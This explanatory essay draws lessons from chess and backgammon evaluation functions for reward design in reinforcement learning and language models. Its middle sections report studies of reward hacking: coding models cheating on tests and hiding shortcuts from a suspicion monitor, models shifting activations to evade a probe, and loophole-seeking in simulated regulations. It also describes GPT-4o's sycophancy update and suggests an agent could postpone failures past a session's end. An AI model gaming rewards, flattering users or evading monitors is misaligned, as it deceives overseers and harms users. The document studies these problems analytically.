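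So a limited agent can serve a goal better by pursuing something else, as a depth-limited chess program does when it maximises material and mobility. But Sorg and colleagues could find good weights only because they could count worms, much as chess programmers count wins. The weights also compensated for the agent's limited planning, so the extra term stops helping once the agent can plan far enough ahead. A developer who installs a better planner therefore has to check whether the term is still useful. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010) went on to adjust the reward while the agent was running, which at least lets the term change with experience.

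### Rewards written by trial and error

Most people don't search for weights so systematically. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning and found that 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. It also studied the consequences in a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent gets thirsty at random and can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Its true score is the number of steps it spends not hungry, and its reward depends on four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

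They tried 5,196 such reward functions and ranked them by the true score that the trained agents achieved. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 produced an almost unrelated ranking, with a rank correlation of 0.07 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones). Switching algorithms could be just as disruptive. With one reward function, agents were well fed for about 232,000 of a million steps under one algorithm and for 107 under another. A reward function that works with the algorithm and discount factor its designer tested may therefore fail with others.

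Booth and colleagues then gave 30 people with training in reinforcement learning an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings. Every available algorithm could learn from the true score, yet 97% of the participants added something to it. The submitted reward was wrong in 53% of cases, meaning that the best policy for it didn't achieve the best true score in every layout of the grid. Of the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 had overfitted. That count may be too high, because a participant counted as overfitting if any earlier attempt did much better with any of three standard algorithms, so the computer experiments are stronger evidence of overfitting.

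The participants' comments show how the wrong rewards came about. Most participants (83%) at some point set the numbers by asking how good it was to be in each state. One gave +1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, +0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for being thirsty but not hungry, and −1 for being both. These numbers rank the states sensibly, but the agent adds up its rewards over 200 steps. Its best policy is to stay beside the water and keep drinking, which earns 0.3 on most steps, because going for food risks getting thirsty on the way, at −1 per step.

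The participants' mistake is a real example of the opening objection. They wrote an evaluation function and used it as a reward. If they had kept the true score as the reward and used the same four numbers as a potential, standing by the water would have earned nothing extra.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

Of the participants' rewards, 83% led to the right behaviour when food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 47% did when the two were in opposite corners. People seem to write rewards that work in the situations they have in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) had proposed a method that relies on this tendency. The robot treats its reward as evidence of what the designer wants, and takes into account the settings the designer wrote it for.

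The method assumes that a designer whose true reward has weights w writes a given reward with probability proportional to exp(β w·φ). Here φ is the features of what the robot does in the training environment when it follows the written reward, w·φ is the true reward it would earn there, and a larger β means a more skilful designer. The robot then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability of each possible w given the written reward.

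Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in a grid world called Lavaland. The designer wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass, and writes a reward for maps that contain only grass, dirt and targets. The robot then has to cross a map that is 5% lava. Any weight on lava would have produced the same behaviour in training, so the written reward is no evidence of how the designer values lava.

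A robot that is uncertain about the intended reward can plan for the worst plausible one. Suppose a short route crosses lava and is worth 5 points if lava is harmless but −5 if it's dangerous, while a longer route is worth 4 either way. A robot that follows the written reward, which has no penalty for lava, takes the short route, while one that plans for the worst plausible reward compares −5 with 4 and goes around. In the experiments, robots that used inverse reward design entered lava much less often than robots that followed the written reward. The method also helped when two sensors that had always agreed in training disagreed on lava, with one reading it as a target. The robot couldn't tell which sensor the designer had meant to rely on, so it went to a target that both detected.

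Unlike a potential, this method can repair a wrong reward, but only by making the robot cautious. "Inverse Reward Design" notes that a robot planning for the worst case would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold, and suggests that the robot ask the designer instead. The method also needs a set of possible rewards that includes one close to the true reward. The paper tests it only in small grids where the robot could work out the consequences of each candidate. The method performed worse when the robot saw the terrain through a classifier that sometimes labelled lava as a target.

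*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the idea to designers who find it easier to write a separate reward for each environment. The method treats these rewards as imperfect attempts at one true reward, which it infers from the whole set. The robot then never has to switch between rewards, so it avoids the trouble Berliner had at the borders between his separate formulas.

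### Length penalties and bonuses

Developers of language models do much the same as Booth's participants, with larger systems. They often try to shorten a model's reasoning, which tends to become longer and more expensive when the model is trained on correct answers. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes the standard fix. A wrong answer gets a reward of 0, and a correct one gets 1 minus a small amount for each token (a word or piece of a word). At 0.0001 per token, a correct answer of 2,000 tokens gets 0.8.

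A length penalty can make a model less accurate even if it stays below 1, so that every correct answer still earns more than every wrong one. This differs from Deep Blue's endgames, where the known result came first and the ordinary evaluation only broke ties. Here, correctness isn't known in advance, and training maximises the average reward. Suppose that reasoning for 4,000 tokens gets 90% of problems right and reasoning for 2,000 gets 80%, and that a correct answer earns 0.6 and 0.8 respectively after the penalty. The longer method earns 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 on average and the shorter 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so training favours the shorter method even though it is wrong more often. *Think Dense, Not Long* reports that simply adding a length penalty often lowers performance, partly because the penalty doesn't match the difficulty of the problem.

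A length penalty can still be worth having. In *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025), a model trained without one wrote increasingly long final answers while its reasoning stayed about the same length, apparently because longer answers scored better. With the penalty, the reasoning and the final answers grew together, and the final answers were shorter. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) compares several ways of controlling length on three models, four sets of mathematics problems and two of coding problems. With every method, accuracy was highest at an intermediate length. A penalty that always favours the shorter answer doesn't target that length, so its weight has to be right.

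That weight can also be misleading. In *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025), outputs became far too long when length had a lower weight than accuracy. They also became far too long when length had the higher weight, because the two rewards were on different scales and accuracy still dominated.

Bonuses have caused the same kind of trouble as in the bicycle example. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes models that received a bonus for citing visual evidence and learned to mention objects without connecting them to what was in the image. Other models learned a template that scored well whatever the input. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, warns that each extra term gives the model something new to exploit, but also describes a change of formula that helped. Some rewards score every step of a solution and add up the scores. If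 three steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, the total is 2.1, and two more trivial steps at 0.9 raise it to 3.9 without improving the solution. Using the lowest score instead gives 0.3 in both cases. This resembles Berliner's repair of the blockade term, where changing the weight would not have been enough.

Removing a bad term is also harder in a reward than in an evaluation. A chess program uses its evaluation at every move, so deleting a bad term immediately stops the mistakes it caused. A reward affects a language model only through training, so the model keeps what it learned from a bad term after the term is deleted. The "Nerdy" personality behind ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins produced only 2.5% of its responses. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, it accounted for 66.7% of goblin mentions, but the habit also spread to other modes through a feedback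 loop in training.

### Penalties for detected cheating

Another kind of patch penalises the unwanted behaviour itself. *HACKTRACE* (2026) tests this on an 8-billion-parameter coding model that can pass the visible tests by taking shortcuts. The reward is R − λψ, where R is 1 if the visible tests pass and 0 otherwise, ψ is a monitor's suspicion score from 0 to 1, and λ is the penalty's weight. With λ at 0.5, a shortcut that the monitor scores at 0.9 still gets a reward of 0.55, while an honest failure gets 0. After 120 training steps at that weight, the model cheated in 81% of cases. At a weight of 1, it cheated in 30–39% of cases, depending on which of two monitors was used. With further training, the rate fell to zero with the HACKTRACE monitor but rose to 51% with the other.

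A heavy penalty didn't prevent cheating when the monitor was weak. Another run set λ to 10 and used a monitor that judged code by the frequency of its words. At first, this monitor was very good at telling shortcuts from honest solutions. By step 240, the penalty had trained the model to largely stop writing comments in its shortcuts, and 339 of 344 shortcuts scored below 0.5 for suspicion. Cheating was back to 46% of passing solutions. The HACKTRACE monitor, which was not used in that training run, still detected 96% of the shortcuts.

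Adding a patch after every exploit doesn't necessarily help. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, recreated 32 real regulations as simulations, leaving out amendments that had later closed loopholes. They trained a language model to propose strategies that scored well under the rules. Whenever a strategy exploited a loophole, they added a written patch, and any later strategy that violated the patch received no reward. The model found 61% of the loopholes that the real amendments had closed.

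Liu and colleagues continued five of the simulations for 100 rounds, and the model kept finding loopholes. In the drug patent and credit card simulations, later strategies used the same trick in language that complied with the patches. The patches had often blocked a visible way of scoring points but left the mechanism behind it in place. Making the penalties in the scoring rules up to 20 times larger delayed the first exploit but hardly changed how many the model eventually found.

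These results probably overstate the problem somewhat, because the reward favoured strategies that beat the previous best score, which encouraged the model to keep searching. The later exploits also often scored poorly, so the patches may have limited the damage. In Deep Blue, by contrast, Benjamin's half-credit for a rook behind a movable pawn removed the reason for the premature exchange. A rule against exchanging pawns in the positions where he had seen the mistake would have been more like Liu and colleagues' patches.

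### Smoothing and freezing a penalty

Berliner advised against sudden steps in the score, and *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tests that advice fairly directly for penalties. Wong and colleagues trained a small language model on coding problems where it could cheat by replacing the tests. The monitor was either a judge, a larger language model that read the answers, or a probe, a small classifier that read the trained model's internal activations. They compared a penalty proportional to the monitor's suspicion, a fixed penalty above a threshold, and dropping suspicious answers from training. They ran each experiment ten times.

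Penalties that made up more of the total reward suppressed cheating better, and the graded form was one way to achieve this. But 40% of the runs with a graded penalty at double weight broke down, with the model giving only wrong answers while its activations shifted to evade the probe. Unlike a threshold, a graded penalty rewards the model for every small reduction in suspicion, whether the model cheats less or hides its cheating better. Smoothing didn't have this drawback in backgammon. Berliner's rule depends on the smoothed quantity being a sound measure, and a monitor's score isn't sound if the model can fool the monitor.

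Berliner's other rule, freezing variables that the program can manipulate, has only a partial equivalent. Wong and colleagues note that many earlier studies ran their probes on a frozen copy of the model, so that training couldn't shift the activations the probe was reading. They used the live model and didn't compare the two. In every run with a probe penalty, the model first learned to cheat in ways that the probe would have missed even on the original model's activations, and only later learned to shift its activations. This suggests that a frozen copy would have prevented the second behavior but not the first. Berliner froze the quantity itself, so the program's choices couldn't affect it. A monitor can't do the same, because it has to read the answer, which the model controls.

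*IR³* (2026) similarly proposes a penalty with a slowly changing weight, which rises while the estimated amount of hacking is above a set limit and falls when it's below. The designer would not have to guess one fixed weight, but the estimate of hacking would have to stay accurate throughout training.

Perhaps the most useful result in Wong and colleagues' experiments is that simulated monitors that were right 90% or 70% of the time and made random mistakes did as well as or better than real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. Random mistakes gave the model no pattern to learn, whereas it learned to exploit the weaknesses of real judges. For example, blocks of explanation after the code appeared in 5% of cheating answers without a judge and in 29% with one. Training against one judge also made cheating harder to detect for three other judges that weren't used in the training. Rare mistakes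 matter more in a monitor than in a game's evaluation function, because training makes them common. A game programmer could leave a feature slightly wrong if it rarely affected the result, as Berliner did with his measure of danger to blots in backgammon.

Wong and colleagues also reduced cheating without changing the penalty. When they replaced some of the hard problems with easier ones, the share of unmonitored runs that ended in cheating fell from 100% to 60%, probably because honest attempts succeeded more often and so received more reward. With easier problems, a stricter threshold and a stronger judge, they lowered the rate of invented facts in a biography-writing task by 86 percentage points. The original judge had made no difference on that task, and the best version with a probe lowered the rate by only 9 points.

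## Testing changes by the final result

A programmer who rewrites a term to fix one bad move may cause several others. Benjamin's half-credit for blocked rooks applied in every position with a blocked rook, and he could look at only a few of them. Programmers usually test whether such a change helps by having the new version play a match against the old one.

Programmers used to rely more on sets of test positions with known best moves. Chess Programming Wiki's *Automated Tuning* explains that small sets lack variety, and that a program that solves more positions doesn't necessarily win more games. Berliner had similar trouble with his backgammon textbook. A match avoids the problem because the rules determine who wins, but it takes a surprisingly large number of games.

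### How many games a test needs

On the Elo scale, a player rated d points above the opponent has an expected score per game of

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

with 1 point for a win and half a point for a draw. A lead of 400 points gives 0.91, and a lead of 5 points gives 0.5072.

The Elo curve is only a model, and human results have deviated from it. *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations* (2025), from the international chess federation (FIDE), cites an analysis of 53,305 tournaments whose results didn't match the federation's own tables. FIDE compressed its ratings in 2024 to bring them back into line. The mismatch hardly matters when programmers compare two versions of one program, because they measure the score directly and use Elo only as a unit.

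To detect a gain of 5 points, a match has to distinguish an average score of 0.5072 from one of 0.5. If half the games end in draws, single results have a standard deviation of about 0.354, and the average over N games has one of 0.354/√N. Suppose the programmer wants at most a 5% chance of accepting a worthless change and a 5% chance of rejecting a real gain of 5 points. The two averages then have to lie 3.29 standard deviations apart, so

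N = (3.29 × 0.354 / 0.0072)² ≈ 26,000 games.

Halving the gain quadruples the number of games needed to detect it. Detecting a gain of 20 points takes about 1,600 games, and detecting a gain of 1 point takes about 650,000. Fewer draws make the results noisier, and without any draws the 5-point test needs about 52,000 games. The chess programmers bob and Don discussed the same problem in the forum thread *obvious/easy move*. Bob needed 30,000 games to get the error down to 4 points either way, which matches this arithmetic for games without draws.

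Comparing the two versions through a third program also takes about four times as many games as playing them against each other, for the same precision. The third program has to play a separate match against each version, and the errors in both matches affect the comparison.

### Stopping early

A fixed match of 26,000 games wastes time on changes that are plainly good or bad. The sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) instead checks the evidence as the games come in and stops when there is enough to decide.

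The programmer first chooses two hypotheses, for example that the new version is 0 Elo (H0) or 5 Elo (H1) stronger than the old one. If half the games are drawn, the new version should win 25% and lose 25% of games under H0, and win 25.72% and lose 24.28% under H1.

The test then keeps a running total called the log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much better H1 explains the results than H0 does. In the simple version in Debian's *SPRT.cpp*, the total is

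LLR = W ln(w₁/w₀) + D ln(d₁/d₀) + L ln(l₁/l₀),

where W, D and L count the wins, draws and losses so far, and w, d and l are their predicted frequencies under each hypothesis. Here a win adds 0.0284, a loss subtracts 0.0292, and a draw adds nothing because both hypotheses predict the same number of draws.

The match ends when the total leaves a fixed range. For error rates of 5%, the upper bound is ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94 and the lower bound is −2.94. After 10,000 games, half of them drawn, the new version passes if it has about 175 more wins than losses and fails if it has about 30 more losses than wins; otherwise the match continues. If the true gain is either 0 or 5 points, the test takes about 13,000 games on average, half as many as the fixed-length match.

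### How Stockfish accepts a change

Stockfish, a free program that regularly wins the computer chess championships, depends on this test. Volunteers lend computers to its public testing system, Fishtest, and anyone can submit a change. According to the Stockfish 16 announcement, Fishtest can use tens of thousands of processor cores.

Stockfish's *Creating my first test* describes a two-stage test. A change must first pass in games where each side has 10 seconds plus a tenth of a second per move, then again with six times as much time. Chess Programming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test* lists the hypotheses as 0 and 2 points for the first stage and 0.5 and 2.5 for the second. A change that only simplifies the code has an easier test, with hypotheses of −1.75 and 0.25. The maintainers still review the code of changes that pass, and may reject one if a tiny gain isn't worth the added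 complexity.

These points are in "normalized Elo", which divides a lead by the spread of the results. Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* explains that the expected length of a test then depends only on the two hypotheses, regardless of the share of draws. Fishtest also counts games in pairs, with each version playing White once from the same opening. Some openings favour White so heavily that White wins whichever version is playing it, and pairing makes those two wins cancel out.

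Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260228-1058* (2026) records a typical accepted change, a small adjustment to the search. In the first stage it won 23,291 games, lost 22,895 and drew 43,286, a score of 50.22%, or about 1.5 ordinary Elo points. The log-likelihood ratio reached 2.94. Counting the games in pairs rather than singly roughly halved the variance of the results. The second stage took another 95,880 games. Based on the playing times in Stockfish's *Fishtest faq*, 10,000 dedicated cores could finish both stages in a little over half an hour.

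Even this procedure would let worthless changes through if programmers could retry them indefinitely. A change worth 0 points passes the first stage one time in 20, and passes both less than one time in 400. The FAQ therefore limits programmers to four or five attempts at an idea. According to the FAQ, the measured gains of accepted changes are also too high on average, because a change is more likely to pass when luck raises its score. When the developers later measure the combined effect of many changes, the total is usually less than the sum of the individual measured gains.

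Still, the small gains add up. The Stockfish project reports that version 19 is up to 44 points stronger than version 18 and wins more than three times as many game pairs as it loses.

### Letting matches set the weights

Developers can also use matches to choose the weights. Fishtest does this with simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), which changes all the weights at once in random directions and moves them towards whichever version wins.

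Suppose an evaluation has a mobility weight of 40 and a doubled-pawn penalty of 50, and the current step is 4. For each weight, a coin toss decides which of two versions gets it raised by 4 and which gets it lowered by 4. The first version ends up with 44 and 46, and the second with 36 and 54. They play two games, and the second version wins one and draws the other. Both weights then move a fraction of a step, here 0.1, towards the second version's values, to 39.6 and 50.4.

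Two games are hardly any evidence, and you can't tell from the result which weight made the difference. But the coin tosses are independent, so over thousands of rounds a weight that matters drifts in the direction that wins, while one that makes no difference gets pushed up about as often as down. Each round needs only two games however many weights there are, and the steps get smaller during tuning so that the values settle.

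The method can tune the search as well as the evaluation, and it accounts for how they interact. It works poorly when there are very many weights, because random changes then outweigh the useful ones, and when a feature comes up so rarely that its weight affects almost no games. The tuned version still has to pass the usual two-stage test.

### What matches miss

Two versions of one program mostly share the same weaknesses. A programmer in *testing question* gives the example of a program with poor king safety. If its author improves its pawn evaluation, the new version may beat the old one by 100 Elo points, but a different program will still attack its king and win. Sedlak, in *self test*, typically found that about half the gain measured in self-testing remained on an independent rating list.

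A gain measured by playing a program against its own earlier version sometimes disappears against other opponents. *An old dilemma* reports that version 2.0 of the program ProDeo was about 43 points stronger than version 1.86 when they played each other. Against another program, 2.0 scored 55.1% and 1.86 scored 56.3%. That difference could easily be chance, but the 43-point gain had apparently vanished. A programmer in *Issue with self play testing* concludes that self-testing works fairly well for adjusting the weights of existing features, but that finding missing features requires other opponents.

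Rating players with a single number also assumes that if A beats B and B beats C, A will beat C. If C beats A instead, and each winner scores 60%, all three get the same rating, which wrongly predicts an even score in every match. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found many such cycles among styles of play in a billion games between people, mostly at the middle ratings, where most players are. A programmer who compares each version only with the one before could in principle go round such a cycle. Sedlak always tested against a fixed earlier release, partly to avoid accumulating errors this way.

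Some faults affect only positions that hardly ever arise. If a fault turns a win into a loss in one game out of 10,000, repairing it raises the average score by 0.0001, and by the earlier calculation, detecting that would take about 135 million games. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260810-1309* (2026) describes a change that made Stockfish better at finding forced checkmates. At the longer time control, the changed version won 65,927 games and lost 65,943. The matches showed only that the change did no noticeable harm, so the developers had to value the improvement for its own sake.

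The rules of chess define a win, but someone still has to decide what counts as "stronger", including how long the programs think and which openings they start from. In Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260218-0454* (2026), a new set of tuned values passed both tests at a very long time control but won only 4,420 games and lost 4,704 at the short one. Another set in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260510-0949* (2026) showed the same pattern, with a loss of about 1.5 points in quick games. The developers accepted both sets, choosing slow play over fast.

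### What makes games easy to check

Match testing needs an exact final result, games that are easy and harmless to repeat, and rules that stay the same. Reward designers can sometimes come close to these conditions, for instance on tasks that a computer can check. Otherwise they use held-out evaluations (tests kept out of training) and trials with users.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) comes close to running a Fishtest for rewards. It compares methods in which a language model writes a reward, trains a simulated robot on it, and revises the reward based on the outcome. It rates the methods on the Elo scale, where the higher benchmark score counts as a win. But the benchmark score is itself a reward that somebody wrote. Of 67 policies trained for tasks with a simulated humanoid, nine reached at least 75% of the benchmark's reward, and raters judged all nine unnatural.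 Scripted robots that hopped backwards or rocked in place scored about as well. A policy for scratching a patient's itch also scored well, although at one point it pressed on the arm with a force of over 3 kilonewtons, enough to cause severe pain. Only two people did the rating, both of them authors, but the problems are obvious enough not to need a larger panel.

A bad version of a chess program can lose 20,000 test games without hurting anyone. The itch-scratching robot was harmless only because it was simulated. For a chatbot, the nearest thing to a match is an A/B test, where a company randomly gives some users the new version and others the old one. These tests are slow. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes one that ran for five weeks on tens of millions of members of a video service and detected a 0.2% rise in viewing of unfamiliar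 titles. The explanations being tested had already done well with an automated judge, but the paper calls doing so necessary, not sufficient, for benefiting users.

Many companies run tests that are too small. Kessler (2026), in *Rewarding Noise*, argues that incentives are partly to blame. If a company credits teams with the raw measured effect of each change, teams gain by running many imprecise tests and waiting for a lucky result, much as a Stockfish programmer would if given unlimited attempts. After one part of Amazon switched to estimates that discount noisy results, teams ran fewer tests and the signal-to-noise ratio more than doubled.

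Users also change during a test, whereas the old version of a chess program stays the same. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that people alter their prompts to suit the model they are given. They may stop asking for things it does badly, which raises the average rating even though the model is no better. They may also fail to discover something new it can do, so the test misses a real improvement.

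User trials can still expose a bad reward, as long as they measure something other than that reward. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a chatbot that Meta trained to be engaging, using reward models trained mostly on annotators' preferences to score its answers. On prompts from users, the reward model scored version 12 above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50–65%. In the week-long A/B test that followed, the share of people using the chatbot barely changed, and those who used it did so 2.9% less. The team had trained the chatbot to raise its reward score past the point where the score was reliable, and afterwards treated any win rate above 65% as a warning. The trial measured engagement, which was the company's stated goal, so it couldn't show whether more engagement was good for the users.

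### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. This version had passed a user trial. OpenAI published two accounts of what happened.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. Other changes made at the same time involved the model's memory of users and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Fishtest is less likely to miss such combined effects because it tests each change on top of those already accepted.

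Before the release, the offline evaluations generally looked good, but none of the evaluations used to approve a release measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried the model in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour felt slightly off. They were not looking for sycophancy in particular, and some were more concerned about a change in tone. OpenAI released the model based on the evaluations and the A/B test despite the testers' impressions, and later called this "the wrong call".

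The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. The updated model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI was worried about emotional reliance and mental health. By Sunday, April 27, the company could see the problem and changed the model's standing instructions to reduce it. On Monday it began restoring the previous version. OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback and reports that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

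The A/B test had little chance of catching this. According to OpenAI, such tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The new reward had trained the model to earn thumbs-ups, so a trial that counted them would favour the new model whether or not its answers were good for people. This was like tuning a chess program to win material and then scoring the test match by captured pieces. A larger trial would have measured users' approval more precisely, but it would not have been a better test of whether the answers were good for them.

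The expert testers' impressions were statistically weaker evidence, but they didn't depend on the buttons. OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the A/B results look good. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should be a better measure, although it takes longer to collect and people can be satisfied with bad advice for a long time.

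### Rising success with a bad reward

Even an accurate count of successes can fail to reveal a bad reward. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of several. A reward model called Robometer scored each attempt from camera images, while the researchers used the simulator to check which drawer had actually moved.

Training raised the success rate from about 17% to 27%. The share of attempts in which the robot failed and opened the wrong drawer also rose, from 14% to 25%. When the researchers used the simulator's record of success as the reward, the success rate rose at least as much and wrong-drawer failures hardly changed. The trained policies behaved the same way when the team moved them to a physical arm.

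Both rates went up because training makes above-average behaviour more common, and opening a drawer scored above average whether it was the right one or the wrong one. Before training, successful attempts averaged 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, but all attempts together averaged only 0.32 because most failures achieved very little. Training therefore replaced fumbling with both kinds of drawer-opening. Counting only results works for a chess match because the rules treat all losses alike, but a robot that opens the wrong drawer may do damage that it would not have done by opening nothing.

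Testing the reward directly can help. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), people wrote rewards that led to more successful agents, and found the work less demanding, when they were given a measure of how well their reward agreed with human preferences. But an overall measure of agreement can mislead in the same way as a success rate. Robometer scored a random success higher than a random failure 85% of the time, but when the failure involved the wrong drawer, this fell to 54%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

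Luo and colleagues therefore recommend a test before any training. The untrained robot makes a few hundred attempts, and people label the failures by kind and check whether a harmful kind scores above the attempts it could replace. In a second task, stacking cubes, the test correctly predicted which of three arrangements would go wrong. The rate of stacking the wrong cube in that arrangement rose from 20% to 69%. The test's predictions were right in all nine of their studies, and seven of those predictions were made before training. The test needs 120 to 512 attempts, compared with 5,040 for one training run, which is few enough for people to label the videos by hand.

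The researchers also found a repair much like Berliner's frozen variables. After each attempt, the simulator returns every object not mentioned in the instruction to its starting position, and Robometer scores the new images. The robot can no longer get any reward for opening the wrong drawer. With this reward, success rose by 14 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by about 2, roughly the same as with the simulator's own record. Like Berliner, though, the researchers had to know which kind of cheating to look for.

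## Searching deeper with a flawed evaluation

Programmers can also leave a faulty evaluation function alone and make the program look further ahead. Ken Thompson tested this with Belle, which won the 1980 world computer chess championship. *Minimaxing* (Kaindl, 1988) reports that he held a tournament between six versions of Belle that had the same evaluation function and differed only in search depth. The version that searched three plies ahead was rated 1091 and the one that searched eight was rated 2320, so each extra ply added about 250 Elo points on average. *Computer Chess and Search* (Marsland, 1991) describes Belle's championship win as perhaps the best evidence up to then that deeper search more than makes up for missing knowledge.

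Whether extra computation can make up for a flawed reward in the same way depends on why it worked so well in chess.

### What the search adds

A formula that only counts material doesn't account for forks, in which one piece attacks two others at once. Suppose Black has rooks on f5 and h5, and White can push a pawn from g2 to g4, attacking both. Before the push, White's score doesn't reflect the threat. Three plies later, the pawn has advanced, one rook has moved away and the pawn has taken the other, so the same formula scores White five points higher. Kaindl's explanation is that a static formula measures what each side has already achieved, while the search shows what each side can force.

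The search rarely reaches the end of the game. In one program's games at a world championship, finished games usually made up less than 0.1% of the positions in the search tree. Most of the benefit of searching deeper comes from applying the formula to positions where it is more reliable, after the captures and threats have played out. The moves that lead there follow from the rules of chess, not from the formula.

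### The horizon effect

The program still has to use the formula to score whatever position the search stops at, and it may choose moves that make this position look better than it is. In *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*, Berliner (1973) traced such errors to an interaction between the evaluation and the rule for stopping the search, and called them the horizon effect.

His thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974), gives an example with a three-ply search. White's bishop is on a4, where Black's pawns are about to trap it. If it retreats to b3, a black pawn advances to c4 and attacks it again, and it has no escape. The search detects this and finds an alternative, the pawn move e5, which attacks a knight. Black takes the pawn, and White then retreats the bishop to b3. The search stops there, at three plies. Black has no capture that wins the bishop in that position,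 so the program scores the line as saving the bishop for a pawn.

On the next move, the program finds that the bishop is still in danger. It also finds that it can take a black bishop with its rook, let Black recapture, and again retreat its own bishop on the last ply. The table shows White's losses in points, ignoring any pawn the bishop might take before being captured.

| White's plan | Loss according to the search | Loss in the end |
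|---|---|---|
| Retreat the bishop at once | 3 | 3 |
| Give up a pawn first | 1 | 4 |
| Then give up the rook for a bishop as well | 3 | 6 |

Berliner had seen programs continue like this for five or six moves, until they had turned a comfortable lead into a hopeless position. Opponents could even encourage it. *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* (Friedel, 2020) describes a 1983 game in which Friedel had a lost position against a commercial chess computer. He refused to take its trapped knight, and the computer gave up its winning pawns one after another to postpone losing the knight. The game ended in a draw.

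The same limit makes programs grab an advantage too early. In another of Berliner's examples, a program opens a file for its rook at once, although the opponent can't prevent it from doing so later. It doesn't wait because a file opened beyond the search horizon adds nothing to its evaluation. Benjamin was still finding this fault in Deep Blue more than 20 years later.

Searching deeper doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Marsland shows a position in which Black's queen is lost, but Black can delay the loss by blocking the attacking bishop with pawns. Each pawn move and the capture that follows use up two plies, so an eight-ply search may score the position as if Black had saved the queen by giving up four pawns.

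### Searching until the position is quiet

The standard repair is a quiescence search. When the program reaches its normal depth, it keeps searching only captures, and sometimes checks and promotions, until the position is quiet enough to score. This resolves Shannon's half-finished queen exchange. It didn't help Berliner's program, which already had a quiescence search, because the pawn move that trapped the bishop wasn't a capture.

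Kaindl calls a position quiet to a depth of n plies if the formula's score for it equals the score from an n-ply search using the same formula. A position can therefore be quiet for one formula and not for another. For example, if an unstoppable pawn is about to become a queen, a material count will soon jump by eight points, while a formula with a good term for such pawns already includes most of the gain.

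Programmers also extend the search in lines where the depth limit is likely to cause errors. A player with a trapped queen can keep giving check, and the opponent has to answer each check before taking the queen. Hyatt (2006), in *Re: What is horizon effect?*, gives this as one reason programs search a ply deeper after every check. The checks then use up the available depth only half as fast. However, extensions take time. Thompson once made Belle count each capture as half a ply, but went back to the old rule after several bad games. Most captures in a search only refute bad moves, and the change made these refutations take much longer to search.

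No set of extensions removes the horizon effect completely. Programmers quoted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Horizon Effect* disagree about how much this matters. Hyatt considers the effect impossible to eliminate. Amir Ban argues that limiting the damage should still come first, because a program's strength is limited more by its exposure to the effect than by its search depth. Berliner himself later found that the effect seldom changed the chosen move when the search was deep enough.

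Any reward measured at a fixed time invites similar behaviour. Gerald Tripard, who wrote a chess program in the 1960s, compared the effect to politicians winning workers' support with generous pensions that fall due after the politicians have left office. An AI agent rewarded for the state of a project at the end of a session could gain by postponing a failure until the next session. As in quiescence search, a designer can delay the measurement until pending events have been resolved, but someone has to know which kinds of events to wait for.

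### When deeper search makes decisions worse

Around 1980, several researchers tried to calculate how much deeper search should help, and their models predicted that it would do harm. In *Pathology on Game Trees*, Nau (1980) studied trees in which every decision that matters has m good moves and n bad ones. He assumed that the evaluation function makes independent errors of the same size throughout the tree. For almost all such functions and trees, he proved that as the search gets deeper without reaching the end of the game, the chance of choosing a good move approaches m/(m + n), the same as for a random choice. This happens because good and bad moves become increasingly likely to receive the same score.

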